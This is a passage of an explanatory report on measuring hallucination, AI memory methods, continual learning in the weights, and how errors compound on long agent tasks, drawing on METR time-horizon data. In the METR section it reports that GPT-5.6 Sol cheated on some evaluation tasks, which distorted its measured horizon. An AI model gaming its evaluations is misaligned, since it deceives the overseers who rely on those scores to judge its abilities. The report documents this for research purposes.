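To measure the trend in hallucination rates convincingly, testers would run old and new models at the same time, on the same questions, with the same instructions and reasoning effort. Because developers withdraw old models, testers should also keep every answer they collect. If they later adopt a better grader, they can regrade the old answers to keep the results comparable.

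The questions should be a random sample of what people ask, including the easy ones, with extra samples from areas such as medicine and law where errors do more harm. An independent body would need to draw the sample from several companies' conversations, with users' consent and without personal details. Each month it could add new questions that no developer had seen. For every model, it should publish the number of answers that were right, wrong, partly right and declined, so readers can calculate the rate they need. It should test models with and without web search separately.

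People would have to check some of the judge's verdicts by hand, and more as models improve. Suppose one model is wrong in 2% of ordinary answers and its successor in 1%. With a perfect judge, a tester would need about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, the number rises to about 3,900.

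## Can notes and retrieval replace learning from experience?

Language models can already use notes and retrieval to remember many facts. Nobody has shown that these tools can replace learning a skill, because almost every test of AI memory uses facts that fit in a sentence. The tests therefore don't cover much of the dispute between Lambert and Patel about learning on the job.

### Four substitutes for lasting learning

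Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI agent to file invoices. In March the agent files an invoice from a supplier called Hartley under "office supplies". The bookkeeper tells it that Hartley's boxes go under "packaging" and its display stands under "equipment". In April the firm changes its accounts, and the bookkeeper tells the agent that boxes now go under "cost of goods". In June an invoice arrives for 500 boxes and one stand. The model's weights are the same in all three sessions, so whether the agent files this invoice correctly depends on what the software around the model has kept.

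| Method | What the software stores | What the model reads in June | Where information gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The full record of March and April | All of it, if it fits | Old sessions drop out of a full window, and the model can overlook passages in a long text |
| Compaction | A summary in place of the record | The latest summary | The summary leaves out details |
| Retrieval | Every passage, with an index of its meaning | The few passages most similar to the request | The search misses passages, or returns old and new ones without their order |
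| Self-written notes | Facts the model picks out, often overwriting older versions | Notes that seem relevant | The model fails to write something down, or writes it down wrongly |

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built a test that closely resembles this example. An agent works through linked sessions in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. One session establishes a fact, such as an agreed refund, and a later one may change it. In the final session, the agent has to enter the right value in a tool. That session doesn't provide the value, so agents without memory almost never succeeded. With memory, success rates on the easiest tasks rose to between 55% and 100%.

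Giving the model the full record worked best when facts had changed. In the main runs, all three models acted on the latest value every time. The bookkeeper's agent would see April's instruction after March's and could tell which was current. But in a pilot with the small model gpt-4.1-mini, success fell to 60% on customer-support tasks that needed several facts at once, even though the record contained all of them. An agent with this weakness might file the boxes correctly but forget about the stand.

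Rereading everything also takes more computation as the history grows. If each session adds 5,000 tokens, the hundredth session begins with 495,000 tokens of history, and by then the agent has reread about 25 million in total. For short histories, the extra computation may be worthwhile. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites earlier work in which reading the whole history beat retrieval for up to about 150 conversations.

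Compaction is cheaper, but its quality depends on the summariser. When Mishra and Mishra's software cut old text to length, the agent succeeded on 0%, 15% and 0% of changed-fact tasks in the three fields. When a language model rewrote the summary after every session, the agent succeeded on 100%, 70% and 100%, because a rewritten summary tends to keep the latest value. By June the summary would probably have the right account for boxes, but it might well have dropped the stand as a minor exception. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on overall recall.

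Retrieval keeps the original wording but can lose the order of events. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. March's and April's instructions are about equally similar to a Hartley invoice, and the similarity score doesn't show which came later. In the pilot, retrieval succeeded on only 35% to 70% of changed-fact tasks, depending on the field. Results were also erratic, with three runs of one set-up scoring 45%, 90% and 75%. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, still scored only 75% on the customer-support tasks with retrieval, compared with 100% when it used the full record, a summary or a store of facts. Clear dates on each passage might prevent some of these failures.

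Notes that overwrite old values avoid the conflict. In the main runs, an agent with such notes succeeded on 70% to 100% of tasks in which a fact had changed. Adding retrieval made the results worse in the pilot, because the search brought back the old values that the notes had replaced.

Overwriting can also delete something that is still true. If the March note is a single line about Hartley, April's replacement may remove the rule about stands. Spencer found a more serious case in a simulated user's records. The software had filed a permanent allergy under current health, and when the user caught a cold, the entry for the cold replaced the one for the allergy.

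Many of the losses happen when the model writes the note, and better search cannot recover information that was never recorded. Spencer checked stored memories against the facts that simulated users had given. Two methods of writing memories preserved 84.5% and 74.6% of the facts correctly. When a fact was missing or distorted in memory, the system later failed 24.2% of the questions about it, compared with 1.6% when the fact was intact. The size of that gap is uncertain, because one model judged both the notes and the answers, and some facts may be harder both to record and to use.

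Even if April's instruction is in the context window in June, the agent may not follow it. Mishra and Mishra call the share of cases in which this happens the ignore rate. On tasks with changed facts, retrieval gave the agent the latest value 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times, an ignore rate of 45%. With a cruder keyword search, the rate was 53%. "Ignore" is slightly misleading, because the old value was often in the context too and the agent sometimes chose it. The rates are also somewhat too high. A person who checked 100 cases found seven in which the agent had used the value, usually in a different format, but the automatic checker had missed it.

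Some apparent memory failures are caution. Claude Opus 4.8, given the full record, succeeded on only 75% of the customer-support tasks with changed facts. In the transcripts, it quoted the agreed refund correctly, noticed that the only evidence for it was the customer's word, and asked for a supervisor's approval. A shop might prefer that to an agent that pays at once. A test that counts only completed refunds gives this caution the same score as forgetting.

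### What memory tests have found

Most work on AI memory has relied on two tests from 2024. LoCoMo tests question answering over very long conversations spread across many sessions. LongMemEval uses histories of about 115,000 tokens and tests whether a system can find a fact, combine information across sessions, reason about time, handle updates and abstain when the history doesn't contain the answer.

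Both tests are easier than their length suggests. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two earlier sessions. A history of 115,000 tokens also fits into a million-token window, so a model can pass without any memory system. Spencer cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answers (6.4%) and found that an automatic judge accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Small differences between high LoCoMo scores therefore mean little.

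Uddin and colleagues designed a harder test, Memora, around information that goes out of date. They simulated ten people with different jobs who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions and contain about 1,170 changes to what the assistant should remember, more than a third of them updates or deletions. To answer the questions, the system must recall something, reason from several memories, or recommend something that suits the person's current tastes.

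Memora's score penalises a system for using outdated information:

score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *F*))

*P* is the share of required current facts that appear in the answer, and *F* is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts on the checklist divided by the total number of facts on it. If a question has four current facts and one outdated one, an answer with three of the current facts and the outdated one scores 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, compared with 0.75 for ordinary recall. The penalty is still mild for some purposes, since an old delivery address can spoil an order even if every other detail is right.

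The table gives scores out of 100 for the weekly and quarterly histories. GPT-5.2 read as much of the conversation as fitted in its context window. The other three are memory systems that stored and retrieved information for a smaller, older model, GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recall, week → quarter | Recommendation, week → quarter | Reasoning, week → quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 → 23 | 55 → 53 | 5 → 1 |
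| A-Mem | 72 → 41 | 35 → 35 | 2 → 5 |
| LangMem | 71 → 39 | 49 → 34 | 30 → 11 |
| MemoBase | 44 → 15 | 69 → 46 | 18 → 1 |

The memory systems' advantage in recall shrank as the histories grew. The systems also lost more points for outdated information over a quarter than over a week. The researchers examined 75 wrong answers by hand, 25 for each kind of question. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. In one, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the system suggested a historical biography. All 25 reasoning errors involved incomplete retrieval, as when a system said a user was within budget without adding up the expenses. A stronger model might reason better from the same memories, but it could not add up expenses the system had failed to retrieve.

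Memory systems can also invent entries. HaluMem, a 2025 test that Mishra and Mishra describe, checks for hallucination separately when a system extracts a memory, updates it and answers a question from it. This helps developers because a false answer based on an invented note needs a different fix from one that contradicts a correct note. Spencer's check of stored memories found an average of 4.0 errors in each user's memory with the better of two methods for writing memories and 8.5 with the other, counting inventions, distortions and statements attributed to the wrong person.

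Good memory did not make a system more likely to abstain when it lacked the answer. Spencer's most accurate design got 132 questions wrong in the long-history test. It abstained on only eight of them and stated a specific falsehood on the other 124. A user who has come to trust the assistant would have little warning that an answer was false.

The best memory system can depend on how long people have used it. Spencer simulated six users for nine weeks and asked about their situation at three points. The "curated summary" below has a fixed size, so it discards old material to make room. The "graph" links people, things and claims, and it keeps growing. The layered system combines a curated summary, a graph and dated records of events.

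| Memory system | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated summary | 81% | 80% | 78% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 75% | 69% | 75% |
| Graph | 76% | 79% | 90% |
| Layered | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| No memory | 16% | 16% | 17% |

A company that ran a three-week trial would have chosen the curated summary, but by week nine the summary was 12 points behind the graph. Its accuracy on questions about the earliest material fell from 96% to 72%. This reversal held when a model from another company regraded the answers, but six simulated users are a small sample. The layered system's lead needs independent confirmation because Spencer designed that system after seeing an earlier version fail on related questions, and has released it as software.

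*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison of 12 memory systems on 11 datasets, also found no design that was best at everything. Graph-based systems handled updates most reliably, while several popular systems that extract facts had trouble replacing the right fact. Mishra and Mishra's good results for a store of facts came from their own simple version, which they built to overwrite old values, so the two findings may not conflict. For questions that depended on time, giving the model the raw text beat most of the memory systems.

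### Learning in the weights

The alternative is to change the model itself. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training a finished model on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A method called LoRA uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, which the developer can later merge into the model.

Either method can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose the correct answer to an old question is 2, and the model computes it as *a* + *b*, with both weights at 1. The correct answer to a new question is 3, and the model computes it as *a* alone. Training on the new question raises *a* to 3, which changes the old answer to 4. Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training on the new question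 doesn't change *b*, because *b* doesn't affect the new answer. A language model has billions of weights, and most of them affect many answers.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, a method called replay. In the two-weight model, training on both questions together would find the solution that works for both. But the set of examples to replay keeps growing, and a modern model has been through many stages of training whose effects all need to be preserved.

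O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how well a small open model, Qwen3-4B, could learn twenty invented facts one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C, and the test questions included how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had been trained on a single repeated statement of each fact, and 46% if it had been trained on 24 varied examples of each. For a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

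How well the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact made no clear difference. If the bookkeeper's agent learned this way, careless training on something unrelated in April could make it lose the March correction.

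The forgotten facts had not entirely disappeared. When the model could no longer use a fact in any answer, the fact's statement typically still had 69% of the increase in probability that it had gained from training. Most wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, so the newer fact seems to have interfered with the older one. Better methods might therefore recover some of the facts that seem lost, although the researchers did not demonstrate this.

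Putting a fact in the prompt worked much better. The original model then gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time, though the grading was somewhat more lenient. Learning all twenty facts from varied examples also lowered the model's average on a small set of general tests from 81% to 62%, and its accuracy at using new facts from its prompt from 83% to 74%. The experiment was deliberately difficult, because most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew, and larger models may cope better. For single facts, though, a note is the better choice at present.

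Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to prevent this damage by changing fewer weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of a model with a table of a million memory slots, each a short list of trainable numbers. The model uses only a few slots for each token. The training method then works in four steps:

1. Count how often the model uses each slot while it processes the new material.
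2. Compare this with how often it used the slot in 1,000 batches of ordinary text.
3. Give each slot a score that is high if the new material uses it a lot and ordinary text rarely does.
4. Update only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment on facts, and freeze everything else.

The score, which comes from document search, is the slot's share of all uses in the new material multiplied by ln[(*B* + 1)/(*n* + 1)], where *B* is the number of ordinary batches and *n* is how many of them used the slot. If a slot has 0.5% of the uses and appeared in nine of 1,000 ordinary batches, it scores 0.005 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.023. A slot that has 2% of the uses but appeared in every ordinary batch scores zero. The method leaves this second slot unchanged because, although it is used more, it probably handles something general such as grammar.

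Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well.

A later experiment found a less favourable trade-off. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory slots to an existing model with half a billion parameters and trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions.

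| Training method | Medical exam accuracy | General trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

The sparse method caused almost no forgetting but produced only about half the improvement. Gupta and colleagues added the slots to a finished model, whereas the 2025 model had them from pretraining, which may explain part of the difference. Another follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), again found that the sparse method taught the model quickly with minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught it little and severely damaged its mathematical reasoning. It seems well established that the sparse method reduces forgetting in small models, but less clear that it can teach a difficult skill.

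Nested learning, Google's design with layers that change at different speeds, is more ambitious. *Nested Learning* (2025) reports experiments on language modelling, continual learning and the effect of adding more levels of memory. The tests of memory levels involve finding items in long texts and answering questions about medical records and research papers. These are reasonable first tests, but they don't show whether a model would improve over months in a job.

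The term "nested learning" is also used for systems that do not change the model's weights. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), the medium-term and long-term memories are caches of earlier prompts and responses. In a test with 310 prompts, the caches supplied 47.7% of the answers. Reusing responses saves computation, but the model does not learn from them.

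### Whether released models learn from use

As of December 2026, no leading developer has announced a widely released general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. In October 2025, Lin and colleagues described models as typically static after deployment, and in June 2026 a survey by Ding and colleagues still described agents that adapt through stored information without weight updates. Training a later version on users' conversations doesn't count, nor does fine-tuning by customers, because each is a separate round of training that someone decides to run. The lack of an announcement doesn't rule out a private system that learns continuously.

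Forgetting is only one reason for keeping weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification. The benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval that a model receives before and after release all apply to one exact set of weights. If those weights change every night, the results no longer describe the model in use.

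The paper proposes a mathematical restriction on training that would let a model learn without changing the compressed file that the developer tested. That would help with software that checks the file, but it would not make the old safety tests valid, because learning is meant to change the model's behaviour. A company would still have to retest the model after important updates or limit what it could learn.

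### Memory in "A Definition of AGI"

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues treat memory as the largest gap between current models and people. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They use a standard theory of human cognition to divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

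| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing new long-term memories (10 points) | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories (10 points) | 4 | 4 |
| – fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil (6 points) | 4 | 4 |
| – avoiding hallucination (4 points) | 0 | 0 |

The authors class hallucination under retrieval because they regard it as a failure to access stored knowledge precisely. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. The classification fits errors in which the model has the knowledge but doesn't find it. It fits errors about Adam Kalai's birthday less well, because a model that never learned the date has nothing to retrieve and needs to abstain.

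Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and search tools "capability contortions", strengths used to hide a weakness. They argue that a long window takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and will not scale to tasks with weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real memory might be an added module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

The score of zero for storage depends heavily on that view. The sample tasks include recalling a grocery list and summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. A product with saved notes can do such tasks, though not always reliably. An employer who cares about the result could fairly give it some points, just as people get credit for work they do with a diary. The zero is easier to defend if it judges the model without its software.

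The total score is also hard to interpret. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights let a system earn nine points for mental speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and doubts that anyone would call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They say a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

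The published scores stop at GPT-5, which is now well behind the leading models. The zero for hallucination in particular needs updating, since some models now guess on only about 4% of the hard questions they fail to answer correctly. The zero for storage would probably remain under the authors' strict reading, because released models still don't update their weights as they are used. In October 2025 the authors thought a full score was unlikely within a year, partly because of these two gaps.

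### Facts, procedures and tacit skill

The evidence favours notes for facts and simple rules. The bookkeeper can read a note, correct it or delete it, and adding one does not make the agent worse at arithmetic. Most of the failures described above have plausible remedies, such as dating every entry, keeping exceptions separate from the main rule and showing the agent when two entries conflict.

Notes can carry some procedures too. The right lesson can let a model complete a task it otherwise fails, but a note can also fail to help or get in the way. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from feedback on their work while their weights stay frozen. On one task, Mistral Large failed all four attempts without a store of this feedback and succeeded in three of four with it. On another, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of four attempts without the store and in none with it.

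Tacit skill, which people have but can't fully explain, is harder to capture in notes. If Patel's biologist can't say how to recognise a macrophage, the agent can't write down the rule, and with only a list of partial rules it might make confident mistakes on unusual slides. The same problem arises wherever people learn by practice, such as judging when a client is about to leave or which bug report is serious.

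But an agent doesn't necessarily need the rule. It could store thousands of slides with the biologist's labels and retrieve the ones most similar to each new slide. So even if tacit skill can't be put into words, that doesn't rule out using retrieval in place of learning. It's still unclear how much skill a model can get from examples that it reads afresh every time.

Notes and retrieval have practical limits. If the 60,000 medical questions in Gupta and colleagues' experiment average 50 tokens each, they total three million tokens, too many for a million-token context window. Retrieval could select a few dozen questions, but a skill may depend on patterns that appear only across thousands. Training can store such patterns in the weights, so the model can use them without rereading the questions. But training doesn't guarantee skill either, since all 60,000 questions raised that small model's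 accuracy by only about five points.

Current tests favour Lambert's position more than they should, because researchers can easily put a fact such as a refund amount into a conversation and check for it later, but it is much harder to test a skill this way. A system could therefore get full marks on every memory test described here without getting any better at its job over a year.

### A test that could decide it

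A good test would use a skill that experts have but can't fully explain, with private material that no model has seen in training. The macrophage slides would work, as would a company's decisions about which customer complaints to escalate. Researchers would start with identical copies of a strong model and give each the same six months of work and expert feedback. One copy would learn by updating its weights. Another would keep its weights frozen and use notes, stored examples and retrieval, with the same amount of computing. A newly hired person would do the same work for comparison.

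Every month, all three learners would handle new cases without help. Halfway through, the laboratory would change how it prepares slides, to test which learners could drop an old habit. The researchers would also repeat a set of general tests to see what the retrained copy had forgotten. They would record how often each learner was confidently wrong.

The last step would be the most informative. If the retrained copy had clearly improved, it and the human experts would each write the best instructions they could. A fresh copy of the original model would then try the job with those instructions, and again with as many labelled examples as it could use. Any remaining gap between the fresh copy and the retrained one would measure the skill that neither the instructions nor the examples had passed on. If the gap were close to zero across several kinds of work, Lambert would be right that continual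 learning is a systems problem. If it stayed large however good the instructions became, Patel would be right that something essential is missing. If the retrained copy had not improved much but the new employee had, the result would show only that today's methods for learning by changing the weights are too weak to settle the question.

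## Do small errors add up to failure on long tasks?

Small errors add up to failure if nothing catches them. LeCun made this argument in the 2024 interview to explain why language models hallucinate. He argued that each token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer outside the range of reasonable ones. If each step fails with probability *e*, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of getting *n* steps right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%, but it falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps.

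The same formula also gives a reason for optimism. A model can complete a task of about 0.69/*e* steps half the time, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.5% seems trivial on a single-step test, but it doubles the length of task a model can manage.

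The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that failures are independent, and that no failure can be undone. LeCun himself called independence a very strong assumption. The assumption that failures can't be undone matters at least as much. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

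### The half-life model

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and runs agents on tasks of many lengths. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts success half the time. The horizon indicates how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

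The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that LeCun's formula roughly fits these data if each step is a minute of the time a human would need for the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each such minute. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

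On this model, the horizon for a success rate *p* is ln *p*/ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, that implies 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people correct their mistakes more often, although Ord noted that mixing the results of stronger and weaker workers could produce the same pattern.

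By February 2026 Ord had dropped the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which imply the following success rates:

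| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 times as long | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower *k* raises the chance of success on very long tasks and reduces it on short ones. The revision therefore makes agents look more capable of ambitious projects but less dependable, because a task has to be much shorter before success is nearly certain.

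### Why the curve cannot show what happens inside a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the falling failure rate cannot show that agents settle into a task or repair their mistakes, because the curve compares different tasks and some are harder than others.

For example, suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 90% chance in each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second because the agents that survive the first hour mostly have easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

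Repeated runs show that an agent's success rate varies greatly between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Much of the failure near the horizon therefore comes from tasks that the agent can't do, or on which it reliably makes the same mistake, so running it again would not help. These failures are not an accumulation of small accidents.

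Difficulty also does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily for longer ones. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks would be much harder than the two-minute ones.

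Zhao found that two models were less likely to get the same early steps right when the task was longer. The study recorded results partway through chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a longer one. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the shared first half by 31.5 percentage points.

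So *e* can rise because the task is longer, even when the model and the step stay the same. In Zhao's experiments, most of the effect for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which for Qwen3-8B added only 144 tokens. These are small models and an artificial task, and strong agents with tools may behave differently. But the result points to the opposite trend from the falling curve, and end-of-task scores could not have revealed it.

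### When one error leads to another

Errors are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models became more likely to make a mistake when the context window contained their earlier mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Making the models larger did not remove it, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. The rise in hallucination over the later turns of HalluHard's conversations may have a similar cause.

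Self-conditioning lowers the success rate only on tasks where the agent can recover from an error, because it makes recovery less likely. If every error were fatal, the task would already be lost at the first one. An agent that misreads a file, for example, is then less reliable while it repairs its work. Compaction can make this worse if the summary keeps the wrong conclusion and drops the evidence against it.

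One remedy is to restart the agent from a point known to be correct. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the true value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. The restart removed both the earlier reasoning and half of the list, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the failures. Either way, someone or something must verify the halfway value.

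### How long the tasks have become

The lengths of task that agents can do have grown quickly, but much less at high reliability:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for GPT-5. The 80% horizon fell from a quarter of the 50% horizon to a fourteenth. A constant failure rate would make it a third. Part of this gap may come from the type of curve METR fits. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Even with both changes at their maximum, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be less than a quarter of its 50%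 horizon.

Estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, then put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks took a person that long.

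In June METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR's newest results appeared on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, compared with seven months in METR's original paper.

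The trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

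Many jobs require 99% success, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how long a task models can complete that reliably. METR does not report one because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

Horizons on everyday company work appear to be much shorter than the chart implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of the METR horizons of similarly capable models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were extrapolated from a general index of capability, which could account for part of the gap. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most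 paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Failures on easy questions

A long task usually contains many easy steps, and agents can fail on those too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly.

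The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of single attempts correctly, and each solved every family of problems at least once. When a family counted as solved only if every attempt succeeded, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some smaller, faster models did far worse. The lowest score among the charted models was 18.6%, although all of them solved at least 98.5% of families at least once. Nearly all the failures were therefore on problems the model could solve, but not consistently.

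If a job had ten steps of this kind and an agent had a 97% chance of getting each one right, then by the compounding formula it would finish the job without an error about 74% of the time.

Two features of the exam limit how far this applies to other work. First, errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so the score measures more than hallucination, and an agent that works only with text would probably do better. Extra reasoning also helps much less with pictures than with text. Second, the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the error rate on easy questions in general must be lower.

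### What checking changes

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and a checker can tell whether a step is right. If the agent can retry a failed step once, and the attempts are independent, the chance that both attempts fail is 1 in 10,000. The chance of completing all 100 steps then rises from 37% to 99%, and the agent makes only one extra attempt on average.

How soon the agent discovers an error also matters. In the table below, it discovers an error only at the next check, then redoes every step since the previous check. The figures are the average total number of steps it takes to complete 100 correct ones.

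| Check after every | 1% error per step | 5% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 101 | 105 |
| 10 steps | 111 | 167 |
| 100 steps | 273 | about 16,900 |

An agent that errs five times as often needs hardly any more work to finish a task if it is checked frequently, but it is practically useless if the only check comes at the end. Whether errors compound therefore depends much more on how much work the agent does between checks than on the total length of the task.

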